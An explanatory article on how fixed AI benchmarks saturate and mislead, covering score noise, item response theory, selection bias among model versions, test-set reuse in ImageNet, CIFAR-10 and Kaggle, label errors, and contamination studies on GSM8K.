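# Why fixed AI benchmarks stop telling strong models apart, and how they change a team's judgement

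## What a benchmark score can and cannot tell apart

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that people use to compare AI systems. The tasks, usually called items, may be exam questions with known answers, programming problems that a computer can check, or requests to a chatbot whose replies a person or another model judges. The result is usually a single number, such as the share of items a system gets right or the share of comparisons it wins against a rival. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) lists measuring progress, deciding which models to deploy and informing regulation among the uses of these scores.

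Developers do much of their benchmarking before anyone outside sees the model. A team building a language model makes hundreds of small decisions about training data, settings and which of several trained versions to keep, and it can't ask thousands of users about each one. So it borrows or writes a test, keeps it fixed so that scores can be compared from week to week, and runs it on every candidate. A version that scores higher becomes the new baseline. After some months, the team has made most of its choices based on the same few hundred test items.

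This routine can go wrong in two ways. First, the scores can bunch together or become a poorer guide to how well the systems do on the real distribution, the range of tasks and users a system meets in use. Second, the team's members can come to count as good only what the benchmark rewards, which is called narrowing of judgement here. Both leave the team trusting a number too much, but detecting each takes different evidence, for reasons that follow from the arithmetic of scores.

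### The noise in a score

Discriminating power is the ability of a benchmark to show a real difference between two systems above the noise in their scores. Some of that noise comes from the choice of items. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger pool that nobody sees. If a system gets a share p of n independent questions right, the standard error of its score (roughly, the typical distance between that score and the one it would get on the whole pool) is

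√(p(1 − p)/n).

A score of 90% on 500 items has a standard error of 1.3 points, and the gap between two such scores has a standard error of 1.9 points. The usual convention accepts a gap only if luck would produce one as large less than 5% of the time, which here requires a gap of about 3.7 points.

Two models' scores are easier to compare when both models answer the same items, as they do on a frozen benchmark. Wang (2025) explains this with exams in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. If A scored 50% on this year's exam and B scored 60% on last year's, last year's exam may just have been easier. If both took the same exam, a difference in difficulty can't explain the gap.

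To put numbers on it, suppose that on 200 items model A gets 150 right and model B gets 156, a lead of three points for B. Treated as two separate samples, the lead has a standard error of 4.2 points. Now look at the items one by one, and suppose the models agree on 180 of them, while B alone solves 13 and A alone solves 7. Only those 20 items contribute to the lead, and its standard error drops to 2.2 points. Statisticians call this a paired comparison. It helps because models tend to find the same items hard, so much of the luck in the choice of items hits both equally and cancels. (Three points is still not a convincing lead here.)

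Language models also add noise because they generate answers partly at random, so a model may solve a problem on one run and fail it on the next. Averaging over repeated answers removes this noise. Wang calculates the effect for HumanEval, a test of 164 Python problems, using two models that each solve about half. If their results are treated as separate samples, a gap must reach 11 points to be significant. Pairing the results by problem lowers that to 8 points, and pairing with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4. Averaging does not remove the noise from the choice of problems. If a team reruns its benchmark ten times and reports the spread, that spread reflects only the randomness of the answers.

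In Miller's worked example, a benchmark needs 969 independent questions to detect a true three-point difference between two models 80% of the time, with a 5% false alarm rate. This looks somewhat too high, because the stated assumptions imply a variance of 1/12 for the question-by-question difference, while Miller uses 1/9. With a variance of 1/12, the benchmark needs about 730 questions. Either way, a couple of hundred questions are far too few to detect a difference this small reliably. With 198 questions and one answer to each, Miller estimates that the smallest reliably detectable gap is about 13 points.

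Real benchmarks are often noisier than these formulas imply, because their items come in related groups. Reading tests, for example, have several questions about one passage. Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error on one such test, DROP. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that the standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

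### Why easy items stop informing

Very strong models are harder to separate than weaker ones, because the differences between their scores shrink faster than the noise does. This happens even though the standard error gets smaller as p approaches 1.

Item response theory, a set of statistical methods developed for human exams, makes this exact. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, use a version in which a model of ability θ solves an item with probability

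P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here b is the item's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, which sets how steeply the chance of success, P, rises with ability. The item's information about ability is a²P(1 − P), which can be derived as a ratio of signal to noise. A small gain in ability raises P by aP(1 − P) times the gain, and a single answer has variance P(1 − P). Squaring aP(1 − P) and dividing by the variance gives the information.

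With a set to 1, a model that improves by a tenth of a unit of ability gains about 2.5 points on items it solved half the time, but only about 0.2 points on items it already solved 98% of the time. The noise in each answer is also lower on the easier items, but only 0.14 compared with 0.50. An item the model solves 98% of the time therefore gives about one thirteenth (0.0196/0.25) as much information as one it solves half the time. A benchmark of 500 such easy items gives about as much information as 39 items that the model solves half the time.

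Items that nearly every model fails are just as uninformative. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that the first GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much more capable. At the other extreme, OpenAI's later o1 and o3 models would probably both score near the maximum on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. Between these extremes, scores rise roughly in step with ability, but models have been moving through this range quickly. Ho and colleagues say that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months.

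The informative items also change as a model improves. Hofmann and colleagues simulated a training run on HellaSwag, a test of everyday inference, and found that the most informative items were very easy at the start and very difficult by the end. A fixed benchmark can't adapt to this change. The problem also affects safety benchmarks. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) finds that, on three of them, the vast majority of items carry little information about a model of median ability.

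Researchers disagree about how far to push this theory. Hofmann and colleagues chose informative items for each model from MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge, and got steadier and more predictive scores during training with a fiftieth as many items. Wang is more doubtful, arguing that no small set of questions can give a reliable signal when answers vary a lot from run to run. The dispute is about estimating the parameters of particular items and relying on a few of them, and settling it wouldn't help a benchmark tell strong models apart if nearly all of them solve its items.

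A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score near its practical ceiling and cannot be told apart statistically. Akhtar and colleagues, who also built an index of saturation, distinguish it from stagnation, where the top systems are equally hard to tell apart but score well below the ceiling. A stagnant benchmark may become useful again when a new kind of model arrives.

### The best of many versions

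A team that chooses between models every week compares far more than two, and picking the best of many scores adds an error that the standard error of any one score does not include.

Suppose a team compares 150 versions of its model with a baseline on 200 fixed prompts. For each prompt, a judge picks the better of the two answers, and a version's score is the share of prompts it wins. Suppose also that every version is exactly as good as the baseline, so its true win rate is 50%. The standard error of each score is √(0.5 × 0.5/200), or about 3.5 percentage points, so a team testing a single version would want to see about 57% before declaring an improvement.

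But the team looks at the best of 150 versions. If the results are independent, the largest of 150 draws from a normal distribution averages 2.65 standard deviations above the mean, according to the table in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, which here is 9.4 points. The best version will therefore appear to win about 59% of the time by luck alone, and about four of the 150 will clear the 57% line. As Arbuzov (2026) explains in *Decision System Engineering*, the winner among equally good candidates is the one with the largest error.

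Real versions usually descend from the same model, face the same prompts and compete with the same baseline, so they aren't independent and tend to win and lose on the same items. *Maximum of sparsely equicorrelated Gaussian fields and applications* (2026) uses the usual way to write equally correlated scores, which splits each version's error into a shared part with weight √ρ and a part of its own with weight √(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation. Only a version's own part can put it ahead of the other versions. At a correlation of 0.8, that part has a weight of 0.45, so the lucky lead shrinks from 9.4 points to 4.2, and the best version appears to win about 54% of the time.

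The shared error remains, however. It can't change which version scores highest, but it moves all 150 scores up or down together relative to the baseline, typically by about 3 points in this example. If the baseline happens to be weak on those 200 prompts, nearly every version will look like an improvement.

If the versions really do differ and the team has no other evidence, the top scorer is still a reasonable choice. But the size of the gain that the team then reports and builds on is unreliable.

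On public leaderboards, the effect can be modest and still matter. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated it for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-engineering tasks, using a February 2026 leaderboard snapshot with 173 entries. Two systems shared the lead at 79.2%, and the researchers attributed an estimated 0.9 points of that score to luck. This is far less than in the example above, presumably because the test is larger, the entries really do differ, and only a few are close enough to compete for first place. Yet seven of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025 were smaller than 0.9 points, and Xu and colleagues placed 13 systems in a leading group whose order the test could not determine. Halving the overstatement would take about four times as many tasks.

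Small tests that a team reuses many times are much less reliable. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) automated this kind of reuse. Over many rounds, they had small Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions, and kept a rewrite whenever it scored better on the same fixed set of items. They then compared the final score with accuracy on 600 items that were not used to choose rewrites. The score exceeded that accuracy by 13 to 20 points when the reused set had 16 items, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256.

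### Five ways a score goes wrong

In a 1975 article on UK monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody uses it for control. People now usually quote Goodhart's law in a later wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law doesn't cover how a measure fails, and a benchmark can fail in at least five ways.

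The first is the ceiling: the best systems run out of items to win, and further improvement has nowhere to show.

Faulty items lower a benchmark's practical ceiling, the highest score a correct system could get, below 100%. An item is faulty if the key gives a wrong answer or if nobody could answer the question as written. If 6% of the answers in the key are wrong, a system that is always right scores 94%. A system that scores 97% must have matched some of the wrong answers, which should worry its developers.

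Adaptive overfitting covers score gains that come from choosing among many versions by the same test items and that vanish on fresh items of the same kind. The lucky winner among 150 equal versions is the simplest case. Nobody has to train on the items, or even read them, because each decision to keep or drop a version carries a little information about those particular items into the model. (Theorists have worked out bounds on how fast such reuse can wear a test out.)

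Contamination means that a model's training data contains test items, their answers or close copies. It can happen by accident, because developers train on huge amounts of web text and people post benchmark questions online.

Training on the task means preparing a model for the type of question in a benchmark without using the benchmark's actual questions. For example, a developer might generate thousands of multiple-choice science questions in the style of a well-known exam and train a model on them. The model does get better at such questions, but you can't tell from the score alone whether it also gets better at science.

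### Telling overfitting from narrowing

Two kinds of new test separate these faults. A fresh test consists of new items made from the same sources as the old benchmark, with the same instructions to item writers and the same scoring rule. An audit test is an independently built test of the same ability that nobody has prepared for.

Overfitting shows up as a gap between scores on the old test and a fresh one. If the 150 versions are all equal to the baseline, the winner falls to about 50% on 200 new prompts. When the versions are independent, that is a drop of nine points, and the team will probably notice. At a correlation of 0.8 the drop is four points, barely more than the fresh test's standard error of 3.5, and the team could easily miss it. Hu and Tang ran into the same limit when they scored the first and current instructions on 64 unused items. This removed the average bias in the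 reported gain, but single estimates were still off by about 6 points. So a fresh test that shows no drop is weak evidence against overfitting unless the test is large.

A team can get part of the same protection in advance by keeping a held-out test unused until the end of development. If the held-out items come from the same recipe, this test catches the same problems as a fresh test and no others.

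Narrowing of judgement leaves no such gap. Suppose that the team's 200 prompts are all single questions in English, and that its judge tends to prefer long answers with headings. Over a year the team keeps the versions that win, and the model's answers grow longer and gain headings. The team then collects 200 new prompts of the same kind and scores the answers with the same judge, and the win rate holds. The team correctly concludes that it has not overfitted. But neither set includes a user on the tenth turn of a conversation, or one who wanted a single line, so the new test cannot show whether the model has become worse for them.

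| What has gone wrong | Fresh test, same recipe | Audit test, built independently |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | Scores bunch as before | Can separate the systems if it has harder items |
| Faulty items | About the same share of faults | Avoids the old faults, may have its own |
| Adaptive overfitting | Score drops | Gain is missing |
| Contamination | Score drops, if the new items are unseen | Gain is missing |
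| Training on the task | Score holds | Gain shrinks or is missing |
| Narrowing of judgement | Score holds | Can expose what the team has stopped looking for |

The table describes what to expect in clean cases, with tests large enough to show the difference. In practice, new items may happen to be harder than the old ones, and a drop on a fresh test is not enough by itself to distinguish overfitting from contamination.

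Careful statistics don't solve the problem either. Xu and colleagues state that their correction concerns further tasks like those in the benchmark, and that its relevance to deployment depends on how representative the benchmark is. Hofmann and colleagues come closer to an audit by checking whether a model's rank on one benchmark predicts its rank on another that targets the same ability. But both benchmarks in each pair are well-known public tests, so developers may have prepared for either.

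A gain that disappears on an audit test doesn't prove that the team's judgement has narrowed. Training on the task also produces this result, and so does a team knowing exactly what its benchmark leaves out and accepting that trade-off for now. Evidence of narrowing has to include the team's own judgements. For instance, outside judges who have never worked with the benchmark might prefer a version the team rejected, and the team might be unable to see why. Or the team might predict that users will like a release and learn from real use that they don't.

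## ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and Kaggle: test sets reused for years

Through the 2010s, image-recognition researchers tuned their systems on two public test sets. CIFAR-10 consists of tiny pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet's set has 50,000 photographs in 1,000 classes. (The ImageNet set is formally for validation, but most papers used it as the test.) Anyone could download both sets with the answers and score as many systems as they liked, so if repeated use ruins a test, the damage should have appeared here first. In a book extract on the website of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt writes that benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did".

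### How much reuse the theory allows

A test can wear out much faster if earlier scores influence which models people try next. Suppose first that a researcher fixes k models in advance and scores each of them on n items. By a standard bound, the chance that any of the k scores is off by more than ε is at most

2k · e^(−2ε²n).

The margin of error therefore grows only as √(log k / n). With 10,000 test items, 100 models will all score within 2.0 points of their true accuracy with 95% confidence. For 10,000 models, the margin rises to 2.5 points.

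In practice, researchers look at one result before choosing the next model. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) pointed out that this breaks the assumption behind most statistical guarantees. In the worst case, the error grows as √(k/n) for k models and n test examples, so testing a hundred times as many models makes the error ten times as large.

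*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a trick that produces errors of this size. If the hidden answers are all yes or no, a cheat can submit random answers many times, keep the submissions that score above 50%, and take their majority vote on each item. Each kept submission agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. With 4,000 hidden answers and 1,000 random submissions, the vote should score about 61%, while the best single submission would reach only about 53% by luck. On any other items, the vote is right half the time because the submissions were random.

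Researchers proposed two defences in 2015. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues put a program between researchers and the test set. A researcher develops a model on the training data, and the program compares its training score with its test score. If the two are close, the program reports only that they are close. If they aren't, it returns the test score with random noise added. The number of checks the program can safely run grows exponentially with the size of the test set, as long as the number of failed checks stays under a limit that grows with the square of that size.

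Blum and Hardt designed a simpler rule for competition leaderboards, which they called the Ladder:

1. Compute the new submission's error rate on the hidden items.
2. If it beats the best published error rate by more than a fixed margin, publish it, rounded to the nearest multiple of that margin. It becomes the new best.
3. Otherwise, publish the old best again.

A competitor whose submission is slightly better than the best so far sees the same score as one whose submission is much worse, so neither learns much about the hidden answers. If the published score changes only when a submission beats it by at least one point, it can improve only about 100 times, however many submissions come in. This limits the number of possible sequences of published scores, which let Blum and Hardt bound the chance of a misleading score across all of them. For k submissions and n test examples, the error is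 at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), which again grows very slowly with k.

The guarantee covers only the best score so far, and it weakens if one person uses many accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the amount of test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. But the rule has little effect on honest competitors. When Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 real submissions to a photo-quality competition under a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin, only a few neighbouring places in the top ten changed.

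Blum and Hardt also suggested that the Ladder may explain why public test sets stay useful despite reuse. If researchers act only on results that clearly beat the previous best, they are following the Ladder's rule without meaning to.

### New photographs by the old recipe

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet to check for damage from years of reuse. For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 new pictures from the larger collection that had supplied the originals. They matched the mix of search keywords within each class, and two of the researchers did the labelling that students had done for the original. For ImageNet, they collected photographs uploaded to Flickr in roughly the same years as the originals. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then picked out those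 that showed a given class. The final 10,000 matched the originals in how often workers picked them.

Every model scored lower on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. For the best ImageNet model, the drop equaled about five years of progress.

Comparing old models with new ones suggests that adaptive overfitting didn't cause these drops. If it had, later models should have lost the most, because they came out of more rounds of tuning on the same images. AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the boom in deep learning, fell from 56.5% on the old ImageNet test to 44.0% on the new one. The best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, so its lead over AlexNet grew from 26.4 points to 28.2. On CIFAR-10, the best model's lead over an early network grew from 9.9 points to 18.0. Across all the models, each point gained on the old test went with a gain of about 1.1 points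 on the new ImageNet test and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 test, and the order of the models hardly changed.

Harder images alone could produce the slope of 1.7, so it is not evidence that newer models had become sturdier. Recht and colleagues sketch a simple model in which each image has a difficulty and each classifier a skill. Making all images harder by the same amount then lowers a weak classifier's score more than a nearly perfect one's. An increase in difficulty that takes the early CIFAR-10 network from 88.5% to its new score of 77.5% would take the best one from 98.4% to about 95.5%, which matches its actual score. The model produces this match without assuming any extra loss for the classifiers that had been tuned the most.

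The researchers showed how easily difficulty can shift by making two more ImageNet tests from the same pool of photographs. The labels were again correct, but these tests used images that more workers had picked. Average accuracy was 3.2 points lower than on the original test for one and 2.1 points higher for the other, compared with 11.8 points lower for the main version. This range of about 14 points is as wide as the spread in accuracy among nearly all the networks since AlexNet.

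These results can't rule out one form of overfitting. Tuning on the old images could have inflated every model's score by the same amount, which would not change the models' order or the slope.

### Luck in the choice of photographs

Much of the ImageNet drop came from the replication itself. Recht and colleagues had matched old and new photographs by the share of workers who picked them, but this share was noisy because only about ten workers saw each photograph. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, explain the problem with two piles of coins. The coins in one pile always land heads, and those in the other are fair. If you flip every coin ten times and keep the fair coins that land heads each time, they look just like the rigged coins, but about half of their next ten flips will land tails.

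The raw pool of Flickr photographs contained many poor examples, and some of those that ten workers approved had passed by chance. The same effect makes the best of 150 equal models look better than it is.

Engstrom and colleagues showed each photograph to 40 workers. On average, workers picked the original photographs 85.2% of the time and the new ones 80.7%, whereas the new ones had scored slightly higher in the first measurement. After correcting for this difference, the researchers estimated that 3.6 points of the average 11.7-point drop remained, give or take 1.5. The slope also fell, from about 1.1 to 1.01 (give or take 0.09), so gains on the old ImageNet test carried over to the new one about one for one. The remaining 3.6 points may include overfitting shared by all the models or may just reflect further differences between the photographs, and the data aren't enough to tell which.

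### One hundred and twenty competitions

Competitions on the website Kaggle avoid this difficulty by randomly splitting each test set into a public part, which determines the scores competitors see during the contest, and a private part, which decides the winner. Both parts normally come from the same pool, so a model that does better on the public part than on the private one does so either by chance or because it has overfitted.

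In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared public and private scores in 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. They looked most closely at the 34 that used plain accuracy. In the largest of these, which drew 35,247 submissions, the two scores agreed closely throughout. In nearly all the others, submissions that improved on the public part improved about as much on the private part.

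The best submissions should show the most overfitting, so the researchers also examined the top 10% separately. Among the four largest accuracy competitions, two showed a visible gap of about one point. The public score was too high in one and too low in the other.

In a stricter test, the researchers calculated how often a random split would produce gaps as large as the real ones. Most competitions had more large gaps than chance would explain, especially among the top submissions. Some of this may be mild overfitting. But the calculation doesn't account for the similarity between many submissions, and with test sets of 100,000 items or more, even a tiny gap can be distinguished from noise.

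Five of the accuracy competitions had a much larger average gap. In one, the organisers confirmed that the split wasn't properly random. Another had about 4,000 items, but they were brain recordings from only seven people. In the other three, the public or private part had between 90 and 209 items. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum to protect against adaptive overfitting. They conclude that differences between test data and real data are probably a more pressing problem than reusing test sets.

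### Why similar models wear a test out slowly

Researchers have found far less damage from reusing test sets than the theory allowed. One reason, besides researchers' Ladder-like habits, is that the models have been so alike. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. Two models would both be right or both be wrong on about 62% of the images if they made their mistakes independently, but the actual figure was 85%. All 66 models were right on the same 27.8% of the images and wrong on the same 4.7%.

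If two models succeed and fail on mostly the same images, their scores tend to be off by similar amounts, so testing the second adds little to the chance of a misleading score. Under the standard bound, about 257,000 models can be tested on ImageNet's 50,000 images before the chance that any score is off by more than a percentage point reaches 5%. Accounting for the similarity between pairs of models raises this number about fourfold. It rises to about 100 million if one also assumes that every model gets a set of easy images right and that mistakes on the rest are independent. ImageNet models' mistakes on the harder images are not quite independent, but they overlap more than independent mistakes would, which should make misleading scores less likely.

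These figures are for models fixed in advance. An adaptive researcher could have tried many other models, and the bound has to cover all of them, which is why such large numbers matter. Mania and colleagues also examined an automatic search on CIFAR-10 that chose its next models based on earlier results. Its models were right or wrong together on about 97.5% of the images.

This good record may not carry over to language models. Many of their benchmarks are far smaller than ImageNet, and Hu and Tang's loops showed how much reuse can inflate scores on a small test. Language models also learn from web text that may contain the test, whereas image classifiers of the 2010s learned mostly from a fixed training set that came with the benchmark.

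### What copying the recipe cannot show

A replicated test set that uses the original collection procedure also repeats that procedure's errors. The makers of ImageNet searched the web for a class, such as "desktop computer", and asked workers whether each result showed one. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) points out that the workers only had to confirm a single proposed label, not choose between labels. The same procedure produced the training images, so a model can learn the procedure's biases even if no one tunes it on the test set.

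In *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues collected better labels for the test images. They gathered suggested labels from several models, and where these disagreed with the old label, they asked five people which suggestions applied. A photograph could now have several correct labels. Each point gained on the old labels corresponded to 0.86 points on the new ones among the weaker half of their models, but only 0.51 among the stronger half.

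The class "desktop computer" helps to explain the difference. More than three quarters of the photographs in this class also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, all of which are ImageNet classes. A system that picked at random among the correct labels would give the official one about 30% of the time. Two of the best models gave it 71% of the time, and an older one 60%. The models had learned which of several correct answers the benchmark's makers were likely to have recorded. The official label usually reflects the search term that found the photograph and often doesn't name the most prominent object, so matching it doesn't reliably show the real skill of recognising the main object.

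That last point comes from *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026). Seven trained annotators relabelled all 50,000 images, with suggestions from AI models, and the study found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. That 12% includes the 3.8% of images that show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. A third of the images needed more than one label.

Their figures suggest that the best classifiers have learned some of these mistakes. Leaving out the images with no valid label, 4,150 of the remaining 48,114 have an old label that the new annotation rejects. A system that was always right could therefore match the old labels at most 91.4% of the time, which is the benchmark's practical ceiling on these images. EVA-02, the strongest classifier in the study, matches them 91.3% of the time, even though it gets about 3% of the well-labelled images wrong.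 The only way to reach that figure is to give the rejected label on at least a third of the 4,150. (In some of these cases the old label may be right after all, since the new annotators weren't experts on, for instance, lookalike species.)

The replication has the same weakness. Recht and colleagues checked their new ImageNet photographs by hand, but Volkov and colleagues estimate that at least 436 of the 10,000 have wrong labels. Their estimate assumes that the two AI models they used to find errors behave the same way on the original photographs and the new ones.

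### From web photographs to practical tasks

Even with perfect labels, ImageNet scores wouldn't show whether progress on ImageNet helps with other kinds of images. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) retrained 19 models with ImageNet scores from 57% to 83% on each of six practical tasks, carefully tuning every model for every task. The tasks included grading eye disease, detecting melanoma, identifying animals in photos from automatic cameras and classifying satellite images.

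Among models above 70% on ImageNet, a higher ImageNet score brought little or no improvement on four of the six tasks. Models can stop improving on a task because they have reached its ceiling, so the researchers compared their results with the best entries in Kaggle competitions. On the eye-disease task, the winning entry scored 0.936 on an agreement scale with a maximum of 1. With extra data, larger images and more varied training pictures, a 50-layer network reached 0.896, while a 152-layer version of the same design, which does better on ImageNet, reached 0.890. The task still had room for improvement, and changes aimed at it raised scores even though switching to a better ImageNet model did not.

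Earlier work had found that ImageNet gains carried over well to 12 other image benchmarks. Fang and colleagues later found that all 12 consisted of images from the web, often from the same search engines and photo sites as ImageNet. The slopes from all these studies show how much the source matters.

| Where the gain is measured | Points gained per 10 points on the original ImageNet test |
|---|---|
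| New photographs, same recipe | 11 |
| The same, corrected for selection bias | 10 |
| Original photographs, better labels, weaker models | 8.6 |
| Original photographs, better labels, stronger models | 5.1 |
| Microscope images of proteins | 2.9 |
| Animals in automatic camera pictures | 1.1 |
| Eye disease, melanoma, crop disease, satellite images | 0 to 0.5 |

Only the large differences mean much, because the rows cover different sets of models and the practical tasks use several scoring rules, rescaled to a 0-100 range. But a researcher who checked only the first two rows would have concluded that ImageNet progress was entirely sound.

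### Rankings and scores

Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, reviews familiar objections to fixed tests, including overfitting and poor transfer to the real world, but concludes that the scientific value of benchmarks lies mainly in ranking models and that the scores matter less. The replications support this view, since accuracy on ImageNet fell by more than ten points but the models' ranking barely changed.

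Rankings can also stay the same despite many random label errors, because such errors lower all models' scores about equally. Hardt's group at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems reports in *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that when annotators are unreliable, it is best to collect just one label per item. Presumably the effort saved is better spent labeling more items.

But ImageNet's label errors systematically favour models that learned from its labels. EVA-02 leads GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, by 19 points on the old labels and by 14 points on the corrected ones. On the 2,763 images that have a single correct label and were previously mislabelled, GPT-5.4 leads by 46% to 36%. The practical tasks provide even stronger evidence against the idea that rankings carry over. Among the stronger models that Fang and colleagues tested, the correlation between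 ImageNet accuracy and the score on a practical task was never above 0.44, and on the satellite images it was 0.05.

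## School maths problems and speech recordings: telling memory from skill

Few language model developers publish their training data, so outsiders usually can't look up what a model has seen. A high score may come from having seen the test items, from practice on that type of question or from real ability, and you can't tell which from the score alone. Researchers have found ways to separate these causes, first for school mathematics and, in 2026, for speech recognition.

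### A second set of school problems

OpenAI released GSM8K in 2021. It has about 8,500 word problems that need only basic arithmetic, including 1,319 for testing. By June 2024 the top models scored over 95%, and the answers had been online for more than two years.

To find out how much of this was memory, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write a new test, GSM1k (*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*). Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one that took a set number of steps to solve, without help from a language model. A second person then solved it without seeing the answer, and the team discarded the problem if the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed every check. The team kept 1,205 of these, chosen so that the answers were about as large as GSM8K's, because models struggle with big numbers.

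Much of the drop in the ImageNet replication came from a subtle difference in how the new photographs were selected, so it matters whether the new maths problems are harder than the old ones. Zhang and colleagues checked this in three ways. When people saw four old problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Fourteen people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones in 15 minutes. Two models trained on data from before GSM8K also did about equally well on both sets, but this is weak evidence, at least for GPT-2, which solved less than 1% of either set.

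The results for eight of the models show the range:

| Model | GSM8K (%) | GSM1k (%) | Drop (points) | Drop with a different prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 82.6 | 75.4 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| Phi-3-medium-128k | 86.9 | 82.5 | 4.4 | −0.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April 2024) | 89.7 | 89.2 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
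| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3 | 85.4 | −0.1 | −1.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | −2.2 | −0.6 |

For a model that solves about 75% of the problems, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of 1.7 points, so a drop has to reach about 3.4 points to be significant. Under the standard prompt, 17 of 63 models had a significant drop and two had a significant rise. If the two sets were equally hard and no model had overfitted, chance would produce one or two of each, so some models clearly did worse on the new problems.

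The results for single models are less reliable, as the last column shows. The second prompt used worked examples from outside GSM8K and a slightly different answer format, and under it several drops shrank or vanished. But one of DeepSeek's maths models showed a drop only under the second prompt. It solved 18.7% of GSM8K under the standard prompt and did 3 points better on the new problems, whereas under the second prompt it solved 76.0% and did 6 points worse on them. Presumably its score under the standard prompt mostly reflected whether it wrote its answers in the expected format.

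GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the other leading models of the time showed no significant drop under the standard prompt. Their developers may have been more careful to keep test items out of the training data. Or the models may have been strong enough to solve new problems whether or not they had seen the old ones. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only model in its family without signs of overfitting, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. (It's also hard to see a small drop up here. At 90% accuracy, anything under about 2.3 points could be luck.)

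Even the models with large drops had learned some arithmetic. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, lost 6 points but still solved half of the new problems, nearly as many as a Llama 2 model 25 times its size.

### Why the drops are not all contamination

A language model tends to assign higher probabilities to text from its training data. If contamination caused the drops, the models that assigned the highest probabilities to GSM8K's test problems should have dropped the most. Zhang and colleagues found a loose relationship of this kind, with a rank correlation of 0.36.

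Several models were exceptions to this pattern. Mixtral-8x22B gave the test problems the lowest probability of any model examined and its instruction-tuned version gave them the highest, yet their scores dropped by similar amounts, 2.0 and 2.6 points. The Llemma models, whose developers published the training data and found a few GSM8K problems in it, had hardly any drop. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops but gave the problems a fairly low probability. Its developers trained it with a second model that scores each step of a solution, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this scoring leaked information about the correct chains of reasoning.

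They also suggest that developers may have collected training data resembling GSM8K, or picked the final version of a model by its GSM8K score, which is adaptive overfitting.

### Correcting the answer key

A fresh test can't show whether the top models have stalled on the old one because of their own mistakes or because of mistakes in its answer key. In 2025, researchers at MIT checked the GSM8K test questions on which any of several leading models had disagreed with the key. They removed 110 questions, mostly because they were ambiguous, and corrected ten answers, which left 1,209 questions in the revised test, GSM8K-Platinum.

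On the original test, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Meta's older Llama 3.1 405B each made 45 errors. On the corrected version, Claude made 2 and Llama made 17. That gap of 15 has a standard error of about 4, so it's very unlikely to be luck. Bad questions had hidden a real difference between the models, and were part of the reason the original test looked saturated.

The same figures imply that the removed and corrected questions accounted for 43 of Claude's original errors but only 28 of Llama's, so Llama's answers had matched the doubtful answer key about 15 more times. Llama may have interpreted ambiguous questions the way their writers did, or it may have seen the answers. Correcting the key improves the measurement but doesn't show which happened.

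### Giving every model the same practice

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) measured the effect of training on the task by giving 56 base models the same practice before testing them on GSM8K and the knowledge exam MMLU. Base models have learned to predict text but haven't yet had the further training that turns them into assistants.

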